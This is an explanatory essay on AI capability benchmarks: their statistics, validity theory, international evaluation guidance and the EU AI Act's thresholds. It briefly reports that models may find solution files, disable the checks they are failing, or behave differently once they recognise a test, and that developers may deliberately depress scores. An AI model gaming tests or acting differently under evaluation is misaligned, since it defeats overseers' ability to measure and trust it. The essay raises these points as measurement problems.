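# AI capability benchmarks and the science of what they measure

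## Benchmarks, capabilities and measurement

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to written instructions. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers consult them when they choose one. Regulators also use benchmarks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's AI Act builds benchmarks into several key provisions.

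The measurement methods behind these uses are still new. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluators do not state precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published draft guidance on benchmark testing in January 2026. NIST's notice introducing the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

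### Items, scores and evaluations

A benchmark consists of test items, each a single question or problem. One attempt at an item is a trial. Evaluators often run several trials per item because a language model's output is partly random and may differ from one trial to the next.

The scoring rule turns answers into numbers. On a multiple-choice item, the rule can simply give 1 for the right option and 0 for any other. On a programming item, the model's code usually has to pass a set of automatic checks. Long written answers are harder to score, and evaluators often have a second language model grade them against a list of criteria. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, says in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that such graders need checking against human judgments on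 a representative sample.

"Evaluation" is a broader term than "benchmark". It covers any organized test of a model's properties, including exercises in which experts try to break a model's safeguards and studies of whether people do a job better with a model than with an internet search. However, the International Network's guidance uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, with a footnote explaining that others often call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for testing as a whole.

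Evaluators also have to say exactly what they tested. The same model can score very differently with a web browser, a larger computing budget or better instructions, so Carro and colleagues treat these conditions as part of the description of what was tested. Searching for the conditions under which a model performs best is called elicitation. Evaluators try different prompts, give the model tools or let it reason longer, and sometimes train it further.

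An evaluator who adjusts the prompt until the score on a set of questions stops rising has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The International Network therefore recommends tuning on some items and reporting results on others, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test.

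### Capability, performance and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, as distinct from its performance on a particular occasion. Linguists and psychologists have long made the same distinction for people. A pianist who plays badly on a broken piano, for example, has not lost the ability to play. Success is therefore stronger evidence of a capability than failure is of its absence. If a model solves a range of hard problems, and neither luck nor leaked answers explain its success, then it can solve such problems. A failure may come from a lack of ability, but it may also come from a confusing prompt or a refusal to answer.

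A propensity is what a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favors people of a certain age or gender. The system can find the best allocation, but because of this propensity it regularly delivers a worse one.

The two properties also behave differently in the mathematics. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, commonly gives the probability of success on an item as

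P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item and a the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is one half, and more ability always raises it. A propensity can be harmful in excess as well as in deficiency. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which produces a hill with a band of suitable values in the middle. One of their items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the long shot and an overcautious one the sure $10, so only a model between the extremes picks the best option.

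In one set of experiments, researchers pushed the propensities of six families of language models in both directions. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. This matters to regulators, who care about what a model will do as well as what it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for AI suggests considering propensities. Most benchmarks, however, are designed to measure capability.

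### A worked example: 80% on 400 questions

Suppose a benchmark consists of 400 graduate-level chemistry questions with right-or-wrong marks, and a model answers 320 of them correctly. Its score is 80%. Another 400 questions of the same sort would probably have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of such differences. For right-or-wrong marks Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

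√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 76% to 84%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

The "95%" refers to the method, which would produce intervals containing the true value about 95% of the time if evaluators repeatedly drew new sets of questions (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). What counts as the true value depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Miller treats the 400 questions as a random sample from a vast unseen pool of similar ones, so the interval is for the model's average over that pool. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) calls this average generalized accuracy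 and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, the model's performance on the fixed set. For someone who cares only about these 400 questions, the simple interval is too wide because it includes uncertainty about which questions were drawn.

On a benchmark of this size, a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better. If a rival model scores 83% on the same questions, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points when the evaluator treats the two scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question, as Miller recommends, would reduce that to about 1.9 points if their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

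The simple formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and often they are not. A benchmark may include ten questions about one passage, or dozens of variants generated from one template, and a model that gets one of them wrong tends to get the others wrong too. On a reading test called DROP, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when it accounted for these clusters.

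Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 school mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across sets. When each set had ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The simple interval was about as wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

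If the chemistry benchmark's 400 questions came in 40 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, its standard error would also grow, by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 2.3. The interval would then run from about 71% to 89%.

The standard error formula is unreliable on short benchmarks. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals instead. The choice hardly matters with 400 questions. For a score of 80%, the Wilson interval is 75.8% to 83.6%, and the standard formula gives 76.1% to 83.9%. But expert questions are expensive to write, and many demanding benchmarks are much shorter, such as AIME, a set of 15 competition problems.

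Better statistics can at least partly repair these faults, but not an error that shifts the whole score in one direction. Adding questions would narrow the confidence interval without correcting such an error. It can arise when the questions have leaked into the model's training text, the answer key is wrong, or the company hosting the model is running a degraded version of it. The International Network also warns of models that find solution files in the test environment or disable the checks they are failing.

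### From answers to a decision

Suppose a government agency wants extra safeguards on any model that can do graduate-level chemistry, and sets the threshold at 75% on this benchmark. Getting from the model's answers to the agency's decision takes three steps, each of which relies on a different assumption.

An evaluator who turns answers into a score has to assume that the scoring rule marks them correctly and combines them in a way that suits the evaluation's purpose. The choice of rule can change the score a great deal. A model with an even chance of solving each problem scores about 50% if the evaluator averages its attempts, but about 94% if one success in four independent attempts is enough. An employer who needs reliable work would want the average. An agency worried about misuse may prefer to count a single success, since a malicious user can keep trying.

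Inferring capability from the score assumes that the questions represent graduate-level chemistry and that the model answered them by doing chemistry. Researchers call the first condition construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) that social scientists turn a loose idea into an explicit definition before designing an instrument, while AI researchers appear to go straight from the idea to the instrument. For example, they may collect exam questions to test "skill at chemistry" without deciding whether that skill includes planning an experiment. Careful data collection does not solve this problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) observes that evaluators can measure a metric consistently and report it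 accurately even when it fails to identify the capability they want to compare.

Finally, to act on the claim, the agency has to assume that skill on the test carries over to the world outside and that 75% is the right threshold. Educational testers call such a threshold a cut score, which the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education defines as a point on a scale at or above which people interpret or act on scores differently. If the questions are independent, the whole interval of 76% to 84% lies above the threshold, but if they come in the clusters described above, the interval widens to 71% to 89%, and the agency cannot be confident that the model belongs above the threshold. Statistics cannot determine where to set the threshold, which depends on how the agency weighs the harm of missing a dangerous model against the harm of burdening a harmless one.

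### Procedure, scale and meaning

People who call for standard measurements of AI may want a standard procedure, a standard scale or a standard meaning, and a measurement can have one of these without the others.

Under a standard procedure, everyone gives the same test and scores it the same way. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST opened a testing program with common data, metrics and scoring, in which model developers cannot see the datasets. Testers still have to decide which parts of the test must be the same. The International Network wants identical scoring in every comparison but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

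Results on a standard scale come in the same unit. Percentages from different benchmarks do not share a unit, because 80% on an easy benchmark is a different achievement from 80% on a hard one. Educational testers deal with this by equating, which uses statistics to adjust the results of different versions of a test so that a given score means much the same whichever version a pupil took. This works for what NCME calls alternate forms, versions that measure the same constructs in the same ways. When two tests measure only similar things, testers can still match the scores, but the match is for a particular group of test takers and might not hold for a new kind of test taker.

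A standard meaning is an agreement about what a result shows. Two countries could use the same procedure and scale for a school exam, but one might treat the results as a measure of what pupils have learned and the other as a prediction of how they will do at university. They might then make opposite decisions about the same pupil. International work on AI testing is in a similar position. The International Network's guidance covers how to choose, run and record tests, but explicitly leaves out how to interpret the results.

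The usefulness of AI benchmarks depends on the answers to two questions. The first is whether governments and developers can agree on procedures and scales before anyone has settled what the scores mean, or whether they need a science of evaluation first, as some researchers argued in 2024. The second is whether any test can show what a model cannot do, given that a successful test can show that a model is able to do something.

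## What policymakers need from an agreed measurement

A law that places extra duties on powerful AI models needs a way to identify them. If legislators use a number to do this, it has to meet requirements that researchers rarely set for their own results.

Policymakers need a measurement that is comparable between developers. If one company reports its average over all attempts and another counts a problem as solved when any of four attempts succeeds, equally able models can score 50% and 94%. A regulator that imposes a duty at a threshold of 75% would then impose it on only one of the companies.

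The measurement also has to stay useful for as long as the law is in force. Many benchmarks saturate within a few years, meaning the best models all score near the top. A threshold on such a benchmark no longer identifies the most capable models.

A regulator has to turn a continuous score into a yes or a no, because a legal duty either applies or does not. Chance will partly decide the outcome for models near the threshold. Ministers and buyers have to be able to understand the result without training in statistics. A company that stands to lose money may challenge the result in court, where the regulator will have to show how it arrived at the score.

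Some of these demands conflict. If a regulator publishes its test questions, companies can check its work, but developers can also train their models on the questions. Replacing the questions every year solves that problem but makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable, whereas NIST's testing program keeps its datasets hidden from developers.

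### What governments have agreed

The main forum for this work began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in San Diego that month, and in February 2026 they published a list of eight areas of consensus and five open questions. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out the list in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

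Most of the consensus concerns how evaluators should work and report their results. They should decide the purpose of an evaluation before they start, match the test conditions to it, and check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, in enough detail for others to repeat it, and state the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow. Members also want uncertainty estimates, attention to different languages and cultures, and an explicit justification for any claim about real-world effects.

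These rules are sensible and would help a regulator defend a result in court. However, they do not name a benchmark, a scale or a threshold, so two evaluators could follow all of them and still produce numbers that nobody can compare. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the consensus as preliminary.

The questions members had not settled are closer to what a policymaker would ask. One is whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, an account of how the property under test could lead to harm. Others are what to prioritize when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

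UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes answers that three member institutes have since proposed. Singapore's institute discusses how to test whole systems in realistic environments. Canada's argues for being as transparent as possible while withholding details such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin with the decision and ask which results would change the next step. The French advice probably matters most to governments, because a test that could not change any decision is a poor use of a small budget.

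Governments have cooperated on tests as well as documents. In July 2026, British and American evaluators jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack, and gives 95% confidence intervals for the results. The two governments shared a procedure and a scale for this one narrow skill.

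### The network's guidance, step by step

The network completed its first best practice guidance in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organizations have built, and it covers evaluations that software can grade automatically. For example, an agency might ask such an evaluator whether a new model can do graduate-level chemistry.

The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test, because the purpose affects how to report the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages for an agency worried about misuse.

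The evaluator must next define the construct, the property that the test is meant to measure. This means defining "graduate-level chemistry" precisely, stating what the definition leaves out, and distinguishing it from other skills that could affect the score. If the questions are long and densely worded, for example, a low score may reflect poor reading as much as poor chemistry.

Once the construct is defined, the evaluator surveys existing benchmarks and reads some of their questions. The network asks evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome of interest. They should also check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard, that its questions are varied, and that the answers are unlikely to have leaked into training data. Evaluators should justify any decision to grade automatically, because automatic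 grading favors skills that a machine can easily score. For example, a single numerical answer is easier to grade than a plan for a synthesis, but the agency may care more about the plan.

The protocol then specifies how the evaluator will question the model and score its answers. Conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and the evaluator has to weigh thoroughness against cost.

The last preparatory step is elicitation. The network suggests separate sets of questions for tuning and for the final test, plus a third set of perhaps two to five questions for exploring by hand. The evaluator also records how much reasoning the model could do and whether its safeguards were on.

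Splitting the questions in this way makes the final score less precise. If 100 questions of a 400-question benchmark remain for the final test, the standard error at a score of 80% doubles from 2 points to 4, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. An agency with a threshold of 75% could not be confident that the model was above it. The network suggests a share of 70 to 80% for tuning as a rule of thumb. It says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more, so evaluators with a large benchmark can set aside a smaller share for tuning.

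This process gives the evaluator a score, a measure of its uncertainty and a full set of logs, but the guidance does not help the agency decide what the score means. The network also left out several kinds of evaluation that are closely related to harm, including tests of AI agents on long tasks, attempts to break safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's ability to do something. The network plans to give agents particular attention in its next round of work.

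The guidance builds on NIST's January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). The draft's first two parts cover mostly the same topics as the network's guidance, and a third covers analyzing and reporting results. NIST asked readers which practices were established and which were still emerging, and when other kinds of evaluation would be more useful than benchmarks. The comment period closed on March 31, but NIST's list of updates up to late November 2026 does not include a final version.

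The responsible center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its latest draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift studies and is open for comment until February 22, 2027. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, a four-stage method with which organizations can build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Such evaluations may suit each organization better, but they give a regulator less to compare.

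### Measurement in EU law

The European Union has gone further than the network and attached legal duties to measurements. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models classified as having "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The evaluations must follow standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art, so providers can comply only if such protocols exist.

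Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training), the size and quality of its training data, the compute used to train it, its benchmark results and its number of users. The Act does not specify a benchmark or a passing score for either route.

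Article 51 does contain one number, 10^25. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than that many floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips perform. Providers can contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), they must show from the model's capabilities that it does not present a systemic risk.

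Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their obligations. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is sound for the test setting and does not come from a fault in the method. It has external validity if the result also holds outside the test. It is reproducible if other evaluators can repeat it and get the same result.

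External validity is the hardest of these to demonstrate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. NIST also lists how well such tests predict behavior in use as an open research question. European providers who follow the code therefore have to demonstrate something that researchers do not yet know how to demonstrate in general.

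On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so the Commission may have to defend in court the measurements it relied on.

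### Why the threshold is a count of operations

A count of operations measures how much computation went into a model, which gives a regulator only indirect evidence of what the model can do. The EU still had good practical reasons for using this count.

A benchmark score requires a model to test, but developers plan and reserve computing power before training starts. Recital 112, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, gives this advance planning as a reason why early notification suits a compute threshold. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it.

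Compute is also fairly easy to calculate and check. If 10,000 chips each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 30 days, the total is about 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. An auditor can compare this with an estimate based on the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 115 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens also comes to about 1.04 × 10^25. Companies may disagree about what to count, but the result does not depend on the choice of prompts.

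A fixed score could also become outdated, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A score that only the best models could reach this year might be ordinary in two years. Legislators would then have to keep raising the threshold and replace the benchmark once it was saturated.

However, the relation between compute and capability also changes. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained at today's threshold with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10^24 operations, and the presumption would not apply. A small model with specialized training in biology could also be dangerous while staying far below the threshold. According to Recital 111, the EU should adjust this initial threshold as technology changes and supplement it with benchmarks.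 The recital also sets the demanding standard that any such threshold or benchmark should strongly predict a model's capabilities and risks.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an outside study of how a capability threshold could work. *A proposal to identify high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models* starts with models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks. It then derives an overall measure of capability using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores on which models differ most. This measure would be closer than compute to what the law is about. But a provider near the threshold could dispute the choice of benchmarks, the weights and the prompts, and each dispute might change the result. OpenAI's leaders have proposed another measure, a model's skill at predicting text.

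The EU's compromise is to presume that models trained with enough compute deserve attention, and to let evidence about capabilities overturn that presumption. This puts a heavy burden on the provider, who has to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, because tests are much better at showing that an ability is present. The same difficulty affects the safety thresholds that AI companies set for themselves.

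### Whether to agree now

One reason to agree on a measurement now is that governments are already making decisions about AI. The Commission can fine providers. In August 2026, the White House finalized voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark from its partnership with the NIST center. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). If governments wait to agree until researchers settle what scores mean, officials will still use scores in the meantime, and developers will choose which ones officials see. Carro and colleagues warn that without well-designed evaluations, governments may rely on incomplete, misleading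 or selectively reported information.

A shared procedure would solve part of this problem even without a theory of what the scores mean. The two companies that report 50% and 94% for equally able models need only a common rule for counting attempts. Shared procedures could also help the science, because if many institutes run the same test in the same way for several years, researchers can check whether its results predicted anything. UK AISI argues similarly, in support of the network's guidance, that agreement among institutes should make evaluations more comparable and so strengthen the science.

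Opponents worry that people will trust an official number more than they should. A minister who learns that a model scored 71% against a threshold of 75% may conclude that the model is safe, even though the score may be low only because the evaluator used a poor prompt. PYMNTS reports that NIST has also cautioned against overinterpreting early results from its own testing program, which so far has only a few datasets and tasks.

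Supporters can rightly reply that unofficial scores cause the same confusion and usually come with fewer warnings, but an official threshold gives a low score legal force that a company's press release lacks. A better approach is for a regulator to let a high score trigger closer examination without letting a low score exempt a model from it. The drawback is that some harmless models will go through expensive examinations.

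The other main objection is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A benchmark score is informative as long as the main way to raise it is to build a more capable model. Once money or legal duties depend on the score, developers have a reason to look for other ways to change it, and the score becomes less informative as they find them.

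Developers' incentives depend on what a score is used for. They want high scores on benchmarks that impress customers, and they can get them by training on similar questions. If a high score brings legal duties, they have a reason to want a low one, which is easier to produce. They can use a weak prompt, give the model little time to reason, or count refusals as failures.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize the standard laboratory emissions test and run cleanly only while it was running. A language model's behavior can similarly change when its input contains signs of a test, even if no one programmed it to. The network notes that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and that how to measure this is an open research question.

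Supporters of early agreement answer that Goodhart's law already applies, because developers compete on public benchmarks and advertise the results. An agreement could at least add defenses, such as secret questions and independent testers who try hard to bring out a model's abilities. Developers would also gain less from making a model underperform if low scores didn't exempt it. They could get around a compute threshold too, for example by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations when the threshold is 10^25.

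But when a test is secret, a company cannot easily contest it and the public cannot judge it. In the United States, even documents about the testing rules are hard to obtain. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House declined to hand over key documents on its voluntary framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on faith in institutions where verifiable evidence is needed. AI testers could partly solve the problem by publishing their scoring rules and old questions while keeping current questions secret, as exam boards do.

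The objections apply much more strongly to fixed thresholds than to shared procedures. A rule about how to count attempts or report uncertainty does little harm if researchers later improve on it. A threshold that decides who pays for compliance gives companies a reason to manipulate the score, and those that benefit from the threshold will resist changes to it. The EU has partly addressed this by letting the Commission amend the compute threshold without a new law. The Commission would still need evidence of how well a new threshold predicted capability or risk.

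## What a benchmark score measures

A regulator needs to know what a benchmark score measures before it can justify setting or moving a threshold. Suppose a developer announces that its new model "has graduate-level reasoning" because it correctly answered 90% of the questions on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions. The score measures the model's performance on those questions, from which the developer infers graduate-level reasoning, a construct that testers cannot observe directly.

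Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when a test score justifies a conclusion about a construct, the underlying trait the test is meant to measure. AI researchers have adopted the psychologists' terms and now disagree about the same questions.

### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists once commonly judged a test by its correlation with an outside criterion. For example, a test of manipulating blocks is useful to an employer if it predicts how well workers will do the job, even though the employer may not care about the skill itself. Testers can also define a body of material and show that their questions sample it fairly. Neither method works well for anxiety or creativity, because no single outcome or list of tasks defines them.

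Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things, some of them observable. They called this system of laws a nomological network. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores behave as the network predicts.

One of their examples is a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but anyone who believes that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. In the example, further studies find that scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career goals. The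 weak correlations also support the anxiety explanation, because a test of ambition should have produced stronger ones. Psychologists now call agreement between related measures convergent validity, and the lack of correlation between unrelated measures discriminant validity.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to state how valid a test is instead of just declaring it valid. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and scores on a creativity test correlate 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with a laboratory task that takes some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% of that variation reflects creativity. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%.

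In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, treated whether a test is an adequate measure as a scientific question and whether a proposed use of it is appropriate as an ethical one. He later brought both questions under validity. In a 1990 report, he defined validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. On this account, the same score can be valid for one use and invalid for another. He also wrote in the report that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can raise or lower it.

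Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that validity theory had become too complicated. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid on this definition because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. On this view, researchers validating a test should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes. According to Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of the instrument, while Messick treats it as a property of the inferences that people draw from the scores.

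### How the accounts judge the same benchmark

Suppose researchers test 100 models and find that GPQA scores have a correlation of 0.9 with scores on other tests of scientific reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl would count this as convergent evidence, but they would also want to see a weaker correlation with tests of unrelated abilities. If GPQA scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a quiz about film stars, high scorers may be good at tests in general rather than at reasoning, and the evidence supports both explanations equally.

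Borsboom and colleagues would still want evidence that reasoning causes the GPQA scores, even if the quiz scores were unrelated. Larger models have usually learned more science from their training text and may also be better at reasoning, so GPQA scores could rise together with reasoning scores even if models answered every GPQA question from memory. To get that evidence, researchers would have to look at how models arrive at their answers, or change the questions in ways that affect reasoning and memory differently.

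Messick would ask what the score is for. The evidence may be good enough for a university choosing a homework assistant for physics students, which it can replace next term, but too weak for a regulator imposing legal duties on models that score above 85%, in part because developers might respond by training models to do badly on multiple-choice questions. Borsboom and colleagues would treat that response as a reason to worry about the policy, but not as a defect in the test as it was before the policy.

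The accounts can also disagree about a test that nobody has studied. If differences in reasoning cause the differences in its scores, Borsboom and colleagues would already call it valid, although no one would yet have grounds to say so. For Cronbach and Meehl, public validation can't begin until the test's users share a theory of the construct. In their example, one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. The same evidence could convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. AI researchers who disagree about whether reasoning includes recalling a known method are in a similar position.

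Regulators have reason to separate the causal question from the question of use. A test can respond to the right property and still be a bad basis for a law, and merging the two questions makes it harder to tell which one a critic is raising. But answering the causal question would not be enough to defend a threshold, so regulators also need to answer Messick's question about use, whatever they call it.

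### What "graduate-level reasoning" could mean

The claim in the developer's announcement also depends on what kind of thing a construct is. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, contrasts several answers psychologists have borrowed from the philosophy of science.

Operationalism, which Borsboom traces to the physicist Percy Bridgman in 1927, equates a concept with the operations used to measure it. Intelligence is then whatever a particular intelligence test measures. On this view, "this model has graduate-level reasoning" means that the model reached a certain score on GPQA under stated conditions. This makes the claim clear and easy to check, and two laboratories that follow the same steps should agree on it.

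The drawback is that the test can never be wrong about the property. A model that had memorized the answer key would have graduate-level reasoning by definition. Each test also defines its own property, so the sentence implies nothing about how the model would do on different questions. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about hunger. Experimenters can define it as the time since an animal last ate, but a theorist who means the body's need for food will reject that definition, because running also increases the need.

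Realists hold that a construct such as reasoning exists independently of any test and helps to cause the answers. On this view, a model could score 90% without having graduate-level reasoning, because it had memorized the answers, or have it and score only 40% because the evaluator's prompt was confusing. This reading is probably closer to what customers and ministers understand by the claim that a model has graduate-level reasoning. But realists have to say what the property is, and it may not exist. In people, the skills that make up reasoning tend to go together, so one label can cover them. If those skills don't go together in language models, "graduate-level reasoning" may not name any single property of a model.

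Carro and colleagues cite a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This makes the realist's position less mysterious, because a capability is then a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, and does not require a separate faculty of reasoning inside the model. Evaluators still have to say what the model would succeed at, and "answer questions like those in GPQA" is a much narrower description than "reason like a graduate student".

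Cronbach and Meehl's view lies between the two. They allow a construct to mean more than the test, but the extra meaning comes from the network. For them, the sentence would amount to a set of predictions, for example that the model will solve new problems of similar difficulty and change its answer when a premise changes. If enough of these predictions fail, the developer should withdraw the sentence or find a narrower construct that fits the results.

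All of these are legitimate uses of the phrase. Problems arise when a developer proves the claim in its operational sense and then advertises the model as if it had proved the claim in its realist sense.

### What GPQA's questions sample

In *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2025) describe GPQA as a set of graduate-level natural science questions that non-experts cannot easily answer by searching the web. They include one about which of Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, would be different in a universe where a magnet can have an isolated north or south pole.

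The right option names the two equations that would change if isolated magnetic poles existed, those for the divergence of the magnetic field and the circulation of the electric field. A student can work this out. Isolated poles would be sources of magnetic field, just as electric charges are sources of electric field, so the equation under which magnetic fields have no sources must change. Moving poles would also form a magnetic current, which would add a term to the equation for the circulation of the electric field. However, many textbooks contain the modified equations, and a model trained on those books may choose the same option from recall and get the same mark. Whether this question tests reasoning or recall therefore depends on what the test taker has read.

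GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions that experts can write in a few lines and that have short, settled answers. Much of graduate work in science instead involves choosing a problem, planning experiments, noticing faulty instruments and keeping a project going for months. A multiple-choice test cannot sample these tasks directly, although its scores might still predict how well someone does them.

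The format also inflates the score. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 90% then corresponds to answering about 87% of the questions without guessing. The correction is larger if the model can rule out some wrong options, because its guesses are correct more often.

A model that scores 90% answers difficult science questions of this kind far more often than it would by chance. If the questions did not leak into its training text, it can probably answer similar ones about equally well. With 403 correct answers out of 448, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93% if the questions are independent. The score is also good evidence that the model can draw on a large amount of advanced scientific knowledge.

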